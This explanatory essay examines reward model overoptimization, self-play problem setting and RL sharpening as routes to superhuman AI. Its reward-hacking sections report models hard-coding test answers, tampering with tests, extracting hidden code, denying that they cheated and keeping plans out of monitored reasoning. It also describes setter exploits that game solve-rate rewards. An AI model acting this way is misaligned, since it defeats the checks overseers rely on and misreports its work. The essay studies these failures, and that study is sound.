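Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens when developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

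Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers replaced human raters with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its rankings from a limited number of comparisons. Finally, they trained a language model to score well on one of the small models and tracked how the large model scored the language model's outputs.

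They plotted the true reward against how far training had moved the policy. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability π(*y*) that the trained policy gives each output *y* with the probability π₀(*y*) that the starting policy gave it:

$$D = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

In the toy case from the beginning, where training raises the chance of picking the good approach from 25% to 90%, *D* is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.75), or about 0.95. Gao and colleagues use the square root, *d* = √*D*, here about 0.98. For reinforcement learning, the true reward closely followed

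$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constant α sets how much true reward the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and β sets how quickly the small reward model becomes unreliable. With the chosen values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula gives the following.

| Distance *d* | Divergence *D* | True reward *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.78 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
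| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.74 |

The true reward peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where its slope is zero and its value is β*d*. The gain is gone at e (about 2.7) times that distance. But the score from the small reward model keeps rising, roughly in proportion to *d*. A developer who watched only that score would see steady progress at a distance of 12, where the model being trained is no better than it was at the start.

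Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because training leads the policy to produce answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, for example, the reward model will continue to give longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model does not explain the fall. If the score were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, the true reward would keep rising by half as much as the score.

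This is a serious problem for a self-improvement loop that relies on a learned reward, because a policy usually has to move far from where it started to become superhuman, and the reward is least reliable there. Distance is only a rough guide to reliability, since a small, well-chosen change to a policy can greatly change its behavior.

The result does not apply to every reward, since a sound proof checker is just as accurate on unfamiliar proofs. The experiment also used GPT-3 models that were too weak to manipulate the scoring deliberately. The researchers warn that their formula may not hold for models that can.

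### What later work found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. These methods include direct preference optimisation, which Alhajir and colleagues used in their first tests. Dropping the reward model therefore does not remove the problem. Correcting for answer length did not remove it either, and may have made it worse.

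The missing piece was how the peak depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. They treat the possible answers as having independent qualities that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers have *M* comparisons, a prompt makes a share *p* of all answers relevant, and the policy may diverge by at most *K*, then the gain in true reward cannot exceed

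$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With *pM* = 1,000, the limit is 3.9σ, and increasing the divergence beyond about 7.6 cannot raise it. With *pM* = 1 million, the limit is 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much feedback raises it by only 38%. The assumptions are simplified, but a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model took the place of the human raters.

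Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of autonomous learning. The limit suggests that this works up to a point, because the first comparisons help much more than later ones, but that human preferences alone can't support unlimited optimisation. Grounded signals, such as a measured heart rate or a completed proof, can carry information that the comparisons lack, so the limit is not an argument against using them as rewards.

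A theoretical result gives another reason to doubt that anyone will find a proxy that cannot be gamed. According to Aouad and colleagues, Skalse and others defined a proxy as unhackable if raising it never lowers the true reward. They found that any non-trivial unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, so a developer who could write one down would in effect already have the true reward. The definition is strict, because a single bad policy violates it, even one that training might never reach. In practice, it matters more how hard the bad policies are to find.

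### Reward hacking in current models

Current models often find ways to game their rewards, at least in programming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, an institute that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, describes agents that write the expected test answers directly into their code or tamper with the tests. Agents sometimes do this after being told not to, while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning. According to the report, the exploits have also come to involve more steps.

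The clearest measurement of cheating comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models on software tasks. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

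The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original METR chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that under the standard method the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

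METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of rival models. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve the published summary, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

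*GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith) reports a smaller gap for an earlier OpenAI model, which scored 13 hours with gaming counted and 5.7 hours without. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so its figures deserve some caution, and two models are too few to show a trend. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, and Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer. Longer tasks extend the range of the measurement, but someone still has to decide how to score an exploit.

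METR evaluated a finished model, so its results do not show what happened during training. But a developer could use the same tests as a reward. If nobody detected the exploits, each one would earn the full reward, and the last row of the table would look like a great success for the loop.

### A loop that stalls and a loop that learns the wrong thing

Reward hacking can defeat a loop in two quite different ways, and the argument about superhuman ability often runs them together.

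A model's reward can rise without its ability improving. A model that writes the expected answers into its code learns little about programming, and once all its attempts pass this way, it has a perfect score and training stops improving it. A model rewarded for its follower count can likewise buy followers without getting better at attracting them, though in that case the reward keeps rising.

The loop can instead produce real ability at something nobody wanted. Extracting hidden source code takes skill, and a model that practises it may become very good at breaking into software. A trading system could become superhuman at deceiving other traders. By Alhajir and colleagues' standard this is progress, and it would even support the claim that a loop can exceed human ability, although not at the task its developers intended.

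Reward hacking is a good reason to doubt that a training loop will make a model superhuman at the intended task, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the model will become superhuman at anything at all. Developers can tell whether a model has stalled or learned the wrong skill by testing it on new tasks with a different verifier. A stalled model will show no new skill, while a misdirected one will often find exploits in the new tests faster than before.

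### How well countermeasures work

The most common protection is to penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked like stopping training early. It kept true performance from falling after its peak but did not raise the peak, although they caution that the result may depend on the training settings. The penalty is therefore of little help to a training loop that has to move far from its starting policy.

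Better reward models raise the peak. Larger reward models lowered β and left α almost unchanged. In the worked example, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the peak from 1.79 to 3.09 and move it from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, because reward models trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Aouad and colleagues also cite work that reduced the damage by combining several reward models or trusting uncertain scores less.

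Fresh feedback looks more promising for a loop. If developers collect new human ratings and train a new reward model at *k* evenly spaced points along the way, Gao and colleagues calculate that the true reward becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With *k* = 4, the peak in the worked example is four times as far out and four times as high, at about 7.2. This supports Silver and Sutton's idea of correcting the reward as the agent learns. However, the result is only a prediction, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. They would probably get worse once the outputs became too good for the raters to judge, so the method is least certain at the level where a superhuman system would need it.

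Asking a model whether it cheated does not work well. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the task allowed.

Reading a model's reasoning is more informative. MIRI cites a finding by the researcher Thaman that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Suppose developers caught all of those and gave them a reward of 0, while the other 28% earned a reward of 1. Hacking would then earn 0.28 on average. An honest attempt earns more than that on a problem the model solves half the time. But on a problem it solves 5% of the time, hacking earns more than five times as much as honesty, and a training loop needs hard problems to keep improving the model.

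A penalty of −1 for each detected hack would lower the average reward for hacking to −0.44, which in theory makes hacking not worthwhile. But training would then favour the hacks that the monitor misses, including those where the model leaves its plan out of its written reasoning. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against that reasoning. METR worries that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to avoid detection. Developers can use the reasoning to find hacks and repair the tests, but if they base rewards on it, they risk making it unreliable as evidence.

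Developers can repair the tests so that a model has no opportunity to game them, instead of punishing it for trying. For example, Epoch AI uses an isolated proof checker for the Erdős problems. Tests for ordinary software are harder to isolate. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, gained access to tests that the task's designers had meant to hide. When the score is profit or follower count, developers cannot isolate it from the system being scored, because the system has to act in the same market or on the same platform that produces the score.

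## Where new problems come from

Even with a sound verifier, a training loop stops improving the model when it runs out of problems that the model solves only some of the time. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each of eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. That is 99% at *p* = 0.5, 57% at 0.1, 8% at 0.01 and under 1% at 0.001. It is also only 8% for an easy problem that the model solves 99% of the time. Training on a fixed set of problems makes the moderately difficult ones easy, but the model still almost never solves the hardest.

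Premise 4 therefore requires a steady supply of new problems. People can write some of them, but a bolder idea is to have the model write its own, so that difficulty rises with ability, as it does when a Go program plays a copy of itself.

### Rewarding a model for setting problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to both set and solve tasks. For each task, the setter writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output, so nobody has to supply an answer key. The solver sees some of these and has to work out the rest, such as the output or an input that would produce it. The setter's prompt includes a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

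The solver then attempts each new task several times. If it succeeds in a share *s* of attempts, the setter's reward is

$$r_{\text{set}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task that the solver solves in one of eight attempts earns the setter 0.875, and one it solves half the time earns 0.5. Impossible and trivial tasks earn nothing.

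Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The system also beat comparable models by an average of 1.8 points, although those models had trained on human-written problems from the tested fields, some with tens of thousands of examples. "Zero" refers only to this stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from a lot of human text and code.

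*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) went further by removing the interpreter. Two copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver, train separately. The Challenger writes questions and gets the most reward when the Solver's answers are split. The Solver's most common answer is then treated as correct. Huang and colleagues report that a model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests, and one with 8 billion gained 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds.

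*Questioning the Questions* (2026) investigated R-Zero's collapse in later rounds. It sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether they made sense. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which between 30% and 80% of the Solver's answers agree, to select for moderate difficulty, but a question with no correct answer also splits the Solver's answers. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are valid, and the filter keeps half of the valid ones and three quarters of the invalid ones. It then keeps 30 of each, so the invalid share rises from 40% to 50%. A model trained on repaired versions of the questions averaged 49.91 across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for a model trained on the originals.

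### Breaking and repairing real code

The most ambitious test of the idea in practical work is *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which a group led by Meta trained one model to put bugs into real software and then repair them.

Each task starts with a container that holds a code repository and the software needed to run it. As the setter, the model explores the repository, works out how to run its tests, and introduces a bug. It submits the change that causes the bug, a script that runs the tests, a list of the test files, and a parser that turns the output into passes and failures. It also submits a second change that deletes or weakens tests so that they no longer catch the bug.

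Programs check all this by running it. The tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail once the bug is in place, and weakening the tests must hide some of those failures. If the bug spans several files, restoring any one of those files must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that the setter did not add irrelevant changes.

As the solver, the same model gets the broken repository without its history, so it cannot look up the original code. It gets no written description of the bug, and its only specification is the set of test changes that would undo the weakening. The system restores the original test files before scoring, so editing them does not help. The solver earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. A failed repair can become a new task, in which the solver must fix both the original bug and the damage from the failed attempt.

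The setter's reward again depends on the solve rate *s*:

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The setter's reward is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 for a bug that the solver repairs in a quarter of its attempts, 0.10 for one it repairs in half of them, and −0.35 for one it repairs in three quarters.

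This seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible, but the solver makes only about eight attempts. If its true chance of success is *p*, all eight fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, and the setter then gets −0.8. Averaged over that luck, the setter's reward is

$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8\,p - 1.8\,(1-p)^8$$

If the solver has a 5% chance of repairing a bug on each attempt (*p* = 0.05), all its attempts fail in 66% of cases, and the setter's average reward is −0.28. The average reward peaks at about 0.37, when *p* ≈ 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. By either figure, the setter does best with bugs that the solver repairs once in every four or five attempts.

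The researchers started from a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and trained it on 512 graphics processors for 150 steps. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, where measurement noise was about 2 points, and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 programming problems. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, but the model saw no such descriptions in this training.

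For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model in the same containers with human-made bug descriptions and tests. The self-play model outperformed this one throughout training. This is good evidence that a model can replace people in setting practice problems, at least for repairing code. It does not show that either model approached the best human programmers, and the 150-step run was too short to show whether the gains would last.

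How much the solver learned depended on the setter's instructions for breaking the code. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the setter made superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. Telling the setter to remove large pieces of code worked better, because the solver then had to understand the repository well enough to rebuild them. Mixing in bugs made by undoing past changes to the code worked best.

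The carefully designed reward, however, contributed almost nothing. A setter that earned +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one did nearly as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the setter to learn what makes a bug useful. But continuing to set new bugs did help. A model that trained only on repairing bugs saved from earlier self-play improved less.

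### How a setter can win without teaching anything

In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a player can only keep winning by playing well. This isn't true of a setter and a solver. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe how a clever setter could earn its maximum reward while the solver learns nothing useful.

The crudest exploit is a test that passes at random with the ideal probability, so the solve rate looks perfect even though the solver's work makes no difference. Requiring tests to give the same result every time does not prevent this, because the setter can compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the solver's code. Identical code then always gets the same result, but eight different repairs still pass or fail by chance. If the setter cannot change the tests, it can hide random failures in the program and scramble the rest of the code until the solver cannot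 find them.

A second strategy uses only legitimate problems but keeps to one narrow kind. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the setter can lengthen the numbers whenever the solver improves. It can also chain tasks. If the solver passes each of two independent tasks 50% of the time, it passes both 25% of the time. Once it passes each task 80% of the time, a chain of six brings the rate back to 26%. The setter can keep its reward near the maximum this way without introducing a new skill.

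Wei and colleagues present these as theoretical strategies, and note that a setter unaware of its own situation might not find them even if it were superintelligent. Their proposed remedies, which are to base the problems on large and varied real data and to keep the setter close to its original instructions, both limit self-play. These limits are awkward for a route to superintelligence, because the setter has to keep finding harder problems without becoming too good at earning its reward.

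A solve rate measures how difficult a problem is at one moment, but a training loop needs problems that become easier with practice. Guessing a coin toss has a solve rate of 50% both before and after training. Zhao and colleagues call their setter's reward a learnability reward and intend it to capture how much the solver would improve. But the reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solve rate, so it can be the same for a hard problem the solver could learn from and for a coin toss. Absolute Zero relies on its interpreter and filters to remove problems whose answers are random.

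### What "zero data" leaves out

Wei and colleagues also object to any self-play without outside data. They argue that it cannot supply knowledge that is in neither the environment's rules nor the model. Someone who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python, but not what real software projects contain, because that doesn't follow from the rules of the language.

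The objection is right about facts that could have been otherwise. No amount of practice with a code interpreter will reveal a new drug's side effects or what a company's customers want. The objection is weaker for knowledge that follows from the rules. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet AlphaGo Zero used them to discover strategies that nobody had known. Similarly, a proof checker with suitable axioms can verify far more mathematics than people have proved. In such subjects, a system's progress is limited by how well it explores rather than by what the rules contain.

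*SPICE* (2025) supplies outside knowledge by drawing problems from a large collection of documents. A Challenger writes a question based on a document, and a Reasoner has to answer it without seeing the document. Because the Challenger has information the Reasoner lacks, the reference answer can come from the document instead of a majority vote among the Reasoner's own answers. *SPICE* reports better results in mathematics and general reasoning than self-play without documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar principle to search agents and relies on an external search environment.

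However, using documents makes training partly dependent on people again, because somebody usually already knew the answers they contain. The method can teach one model what many people know and give it varied practice, but a loop meant to go beyond human knowledge also needs problems whose answers aren't in any document.

Even a small amount of outside material can broaden the range of problems a setter produces. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,000 queries under each of several conditions and estimated how many effectively distinct kinds the queries covered. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced about 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. A sample of 175 human-written tasks contained 20 kinds, and when the setter drew on all of them as examples, its queries covered about 29. This suggests that a setter can go beyond its examples as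 well as copy them, though variety of topic does not guarantee that the problems are useful.

### When self-play collapses

Yu and colleagues also show how quickly a training loop can stop improving a model. They repeatedly trained two mathematics models on answers the models had labelled themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse, which the researchers attribute to the build-up of wrong labels.

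One way to prevent this is to improve the reward, and another is to control which problems enter training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a study that tested the two separately. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and predict their output, much as in Absolute Zero. They used a gate that let a program into the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When the gate was off, any response that the system could parse got in.

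They also varied the solver's reward. In some runs it came from executing the program, and in others from the share of the solver's 16 answers that agreed. They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operations, where every program that runs gives exactly one whole number.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
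| On | Execution | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Execution | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Every Python run without the gate collapsed, but with the gate on, even a solver rewarded only for agreement among its own answers learned well. Chen and colleagues summarise the study as finding that collapse is the default when either the gate or the reward fails, but in these results the gate alone was enough to prevent collapse.

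The two rewards failed for different reasons. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned them full reward. Solvers rewarded by execution were scored accurately, but the pool filled with practically unsolvable problems, in which a program's output depended on chance or on how the computer displayed a number. The tiny language cannot produce such programs, and solvers rewarded by execution stayed near their starting level in it.

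Pu and colleagues conclude that controlling the data matters more than refining the reward. Their setter's reward may have made the collapse more likely, though. It was 1 − *s* even when *s* was 0, so a program with an unpredictable output received the maximum reward, whereas Absolute Zero gives such a program none. The gate also works by executing code, so the loop still relies on an environment. The result shows that an environment can keep a loop stable by checking the questions, even if it never marks the answers.

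The gate could make some mistakes without ruining training. Final accuracy was still 65% when it let through 20% of the programs it should have rejected, but 0.4% when it let through 40%. The exact threshold is uncertain. A run that let through 5% from the start ended at 67%, while one that began letting through 5% after 150 steps had fallen to 42% by step 450. Pu and colleagues think self-play tolerates less noise than training on fixed problems, because bad problems also influence what the setter writes next.

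With a strict gate, the loop stayed stable but eventually stopped learning. When both roles received execution rewards, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps, while the setter was still contributing new problems. It then improved more slowly by reusing old problems, and stagnated after about step 440. In a similar run with agreement rewards, less than 1% of the setter's proposals were usable by the late stages. Loosening the gate did not help, and the researchers suggest occasionally adding problems from outside. This counts against premise 4 more than the collapses do, because the only thing that went wrong was that the supply of new problems ran out.

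### Setting problems that lead somewhere

A setter may keep producing useful problems for longer if it has target problems to work toward. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve as many as possible of 3,323 mathematics problems stated in Lean. For each unsolved target, the setter writes a simpler, related problem. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and how clearly stated the new problem is. The setter's solve-rate reward is multiplied by the Guide's score, so a problem of perfect difficulty earns little if it is convoluted or irrelevant.

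Without the Guide, the setter learned to write problems that joined many alternative conclusions with "or". Eventually more than 80% of its problems took this form, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the setter's conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These problems gave the solver more to practise on, but it solved fewer targets.

The full system kept improving over 200 rounds. It solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. The 7-billion-parameter solver also overtook a related 671-billion-parameter model that had four attempts at each target. That comparison favors self-play, because the smaller model had by then generated 6.3 million outputs, about 1,900 per target. But ordinary reinforcement learning also relied heavily on repeated attempts, and the researchers project that self-play would eventually solve about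 7% more of the targets than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The projected final solve rate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a smaller difference than the strange problems might suggest, and such projections varied by up to 1.1 points. Showing the setter an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. When the setter had neither a target nor a Guide, it produced many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

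Keeping the setter fixed also prevented it from gaming its reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the setter could write. AlphaProof used a fixed setter to generate its variations during the Mathematical Olympiad. That may be enough for a few days' work on six problems, but a long loop needs a setter that improves. Bailey and colleagues say the Guide would probably have to improve too, since useful stepping stones change as the solver gets better.

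How the solver was trained also mattered. One common method made the solver so predictable that it either always or never solved a given problem. Almost every solve rate was then 0 or 1, so the setter had nothing to learn from.

### Schaul's conditions and open-endedness

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind considers a closed system, which receives no new input from outside. Schaul argues that an agent in such a system can master any desired ability if three conditions hold: the feedback is informative enough and matches what an outside observer wants, the agent's experience covers a broad enough range, and the agent has enough capacity and computing power.

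Self-play has mostly failed when it didn't meet one of the first two conditions, accurate feedback and broad coverage. Feedback from R-Zero's majority vote and from Pu and colleagues' agreement reward became less accurate over time. One-line bugs and ever-longer multiplications give accurate feedback, but on too narrow a range of problems. Coverage is harder to monitor, because training on a narrow range can show high rewards and well-chosen difficulties until the model stops learning.

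Schaul's conditions describe when a loop could succeed, not how to ensure that it does. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, including Schaul, supplied a standard for the stream of problems itself in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system open-ended, for a particular observer, if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting the system's product number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The two requirements are

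$$\text{novel: for all } T > t \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$$

$$\text{learnable: } \ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T) \text{ whenever } t < t' < T$$

If the observer stops learning at any point, later products eventually become harder to predict. If the observer keeps studying, they become easier.

A stream of random numbers fails the learnability requirement, because studying more of them does not help. A repeating pattern can be learned, but an observer who has learned it sees nothing new, so it fails the novelty requirement. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human players, though only within Go, because players found its moves surprising and could learn from them.

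The definition captures what premise 4 requires better than a solve rate does, since it rules out the coin toss. But it is much harder to turn into a reward, because someone would have to train a model on one problem and then test whether it does better on later ones. Bailey and colleagues suggest an easier approximation, rewarding the setter for problems that soon lead to a solved target, though this only works if somebody supplies the targets.

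### People still choose the goals

In all these experiments, the models set individual problems within a framework that people had chosen and repeatedly adjusted. Zhao and colleagues chose Python puzzles, and Wei and colleagues chose which repositories to use and how to tell the setter to create bugs. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after reading the generated problems and noting what was wrong with them.

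The computer scientist Zitong Yang considers this a basic limit of current systems. He completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford in March 2026 and was about to join OpenAI when Der Spiegel interviewed him. In his view, a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would break that into smaller tasks itself (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Today's models cannot do this, and people still decide which part of the code the models should improve.

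Yang is talking mainly about automated AI research, but the point applies here too. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging whether a proposed research direction is sound from deciding which directions to consider. The first is a kind of checking, and researchers can test how well models do it. The second comes before any check, as does noticing that a question is no longer worth asking. A loop with a reliable verifier and varied problems could keep improving at something that no longer matters, and its rewards would not show this.

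Others think machines can learn to choose problems. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised more than $650 million to build AI that poses its own research questions and learns from answering them. Schlak reports that the founders are guarded about their methods.

The objection is weak against superhuman ability at a single task. People gave AlphaGo Zero the goal of winning at Go, and that did not limit how well it played. The objection is much stronger against superintelligence, because if people have to pick each field, build its environment and fix its problem setter when the problems stop being useful, progress across fields can be no faster than that work.

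## Whether practice adds ability or only makes existing ability reliable

A training loop with a sound verifier and plenty of problems will make a model succeed more often, but premise 5 requires the gains to include things the starting model could not do. Researchers call it sharpening when training makes a model reliably produce answers it could already produce occasionally. The alternative is discovery, in which the model learns to solve problems it practically never solved before. The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would produce a correct proof, as even random typing would.

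### Measuring the difference with pass@k

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. On average, it solves 2% of the problems with one attempt at each and 87% with 100. Suppose training produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, however many attempts it gets. With one attempt, the trained model is 30 times as likely to be right, but the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts because the trained model can no longer solve the other 40% of the problems. If training had instead led the model to discover new abilities, it would stay ahead even with many attempts.

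Training that only makes existing ability reliable could still produce a superhuman system. If one in 1,000 of a base model's attempts gives a better answer than any person's, and the verifier can recognise it, training only has to make the model give that answer reliably.

Making individual steps more reliable can also lead to discoveries. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never include a success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the proof 12% of the time. It could already do every step before training, but not reliably enough to complete the proof in any practical number of attempts. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites two studies suggesting that models learn to combine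 existing skills through RLVR. How far they can learn completely new skills remains unclear.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and mathematical questions about images. Most of the mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually solved more. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

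The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems.

| Training steps | Similar problems: 1 attempt | Similar problems: 256 attempts | MATH500: 1 attempt | MATH500: 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
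| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By the end, the model scored 18 points higher on the similar problems with one attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved 43 fewer of the 821. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

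The decline is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. All six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. Three of them also matched or slightly beat the base model on the similar problems. The clear losses came from longer training.

Such losses can occur even with a perfect verifier. Suppose a model solves a problem with approach A 30% of the time and with approach B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Training then rewards A three times as often as B. In a toy case like the one at the start, with a step size of 1, A goes from three times as common as B to about five times as common after four rounds. If the model carries this preference over to other problems, it will seldom try B, even where only B works.

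Yue and colleagues contrast this with distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. So the small model could learn more than its own practice had taught it. They also found plenty of room to make existing ability more reliable, since the models trained by practice scored over 40 points lower with one attempt than the base model did with 256.

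### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, and a lucky guess becomes more likely as *k*, the number of attempts at each problem, grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts at each.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, with a separate 8-billion-parameter model judging the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

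They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts, and 90% of those attempts reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the rest. The mean reward is 0.26. Correct reasoning earns an average advantage of 0.90 − 0.26 = +0.64, and incorrect reasoning earns 0.10 − 0.26 = −0.16, so training makes correct reasoning more common. But this would also happen if training only sharpened existing ability, since the model already reasoned correctly in 20% of its attempts.

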